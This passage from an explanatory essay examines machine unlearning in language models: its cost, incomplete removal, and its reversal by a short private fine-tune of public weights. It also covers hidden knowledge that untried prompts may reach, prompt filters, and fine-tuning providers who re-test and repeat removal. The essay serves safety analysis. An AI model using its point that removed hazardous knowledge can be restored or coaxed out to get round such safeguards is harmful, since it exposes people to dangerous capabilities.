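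The calculation for the 7-billion-weight model ran on a single high-end chip, and adding the stored change later takes almost no computation. But the method does not guarantee complete removal, and the model's answers on the removed subject are often gibberish. The provider also has to know what to remove. A stored change that suppresses hazardous biology would not prevent a false accusation that a customer's training later created. To prevent the accusation this way, the provider would have to remove the family tie in advance, along with every true answer that depends on it.

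### Who can train the model?

Unlearning that a short fine-tune can reverse gives very little protection against someone who can train the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run that fine-tune in private, where no provider can repeat the removal. A low score on tests of the removed knowledge at release is therefore no reason to publish the weights if that knowledge would be dangerous in a single person's hands. McKinney and colleagues state that their method does not protect models whose weights are public.

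Most people, though, use a chatbot they can't train. For them, a fact the model no longer produces is much harder to reach, even if it is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger accept that this may be enough for safety, but they argue that it is difficult to measure how hard a hidden fact is to reach, because a clever prompt that nobody has tried may reveal it. Hu and colleagues suggest adding filters that check prompts, which could also block some attempts to use a model after somebody has restored its knowledge.

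Both positions are right about the cases they describe, and companies that sell fine-tuning are an intermediate case. Their customers can train the model, but the companies can inspect the result, run the held-out recovery test and repeat the removal before anyone uses it. That may be enough for a person who wants a private fact removed from a hosted chatbot, as long as the company tests more than the question used for unlearning and never publishes the weights.
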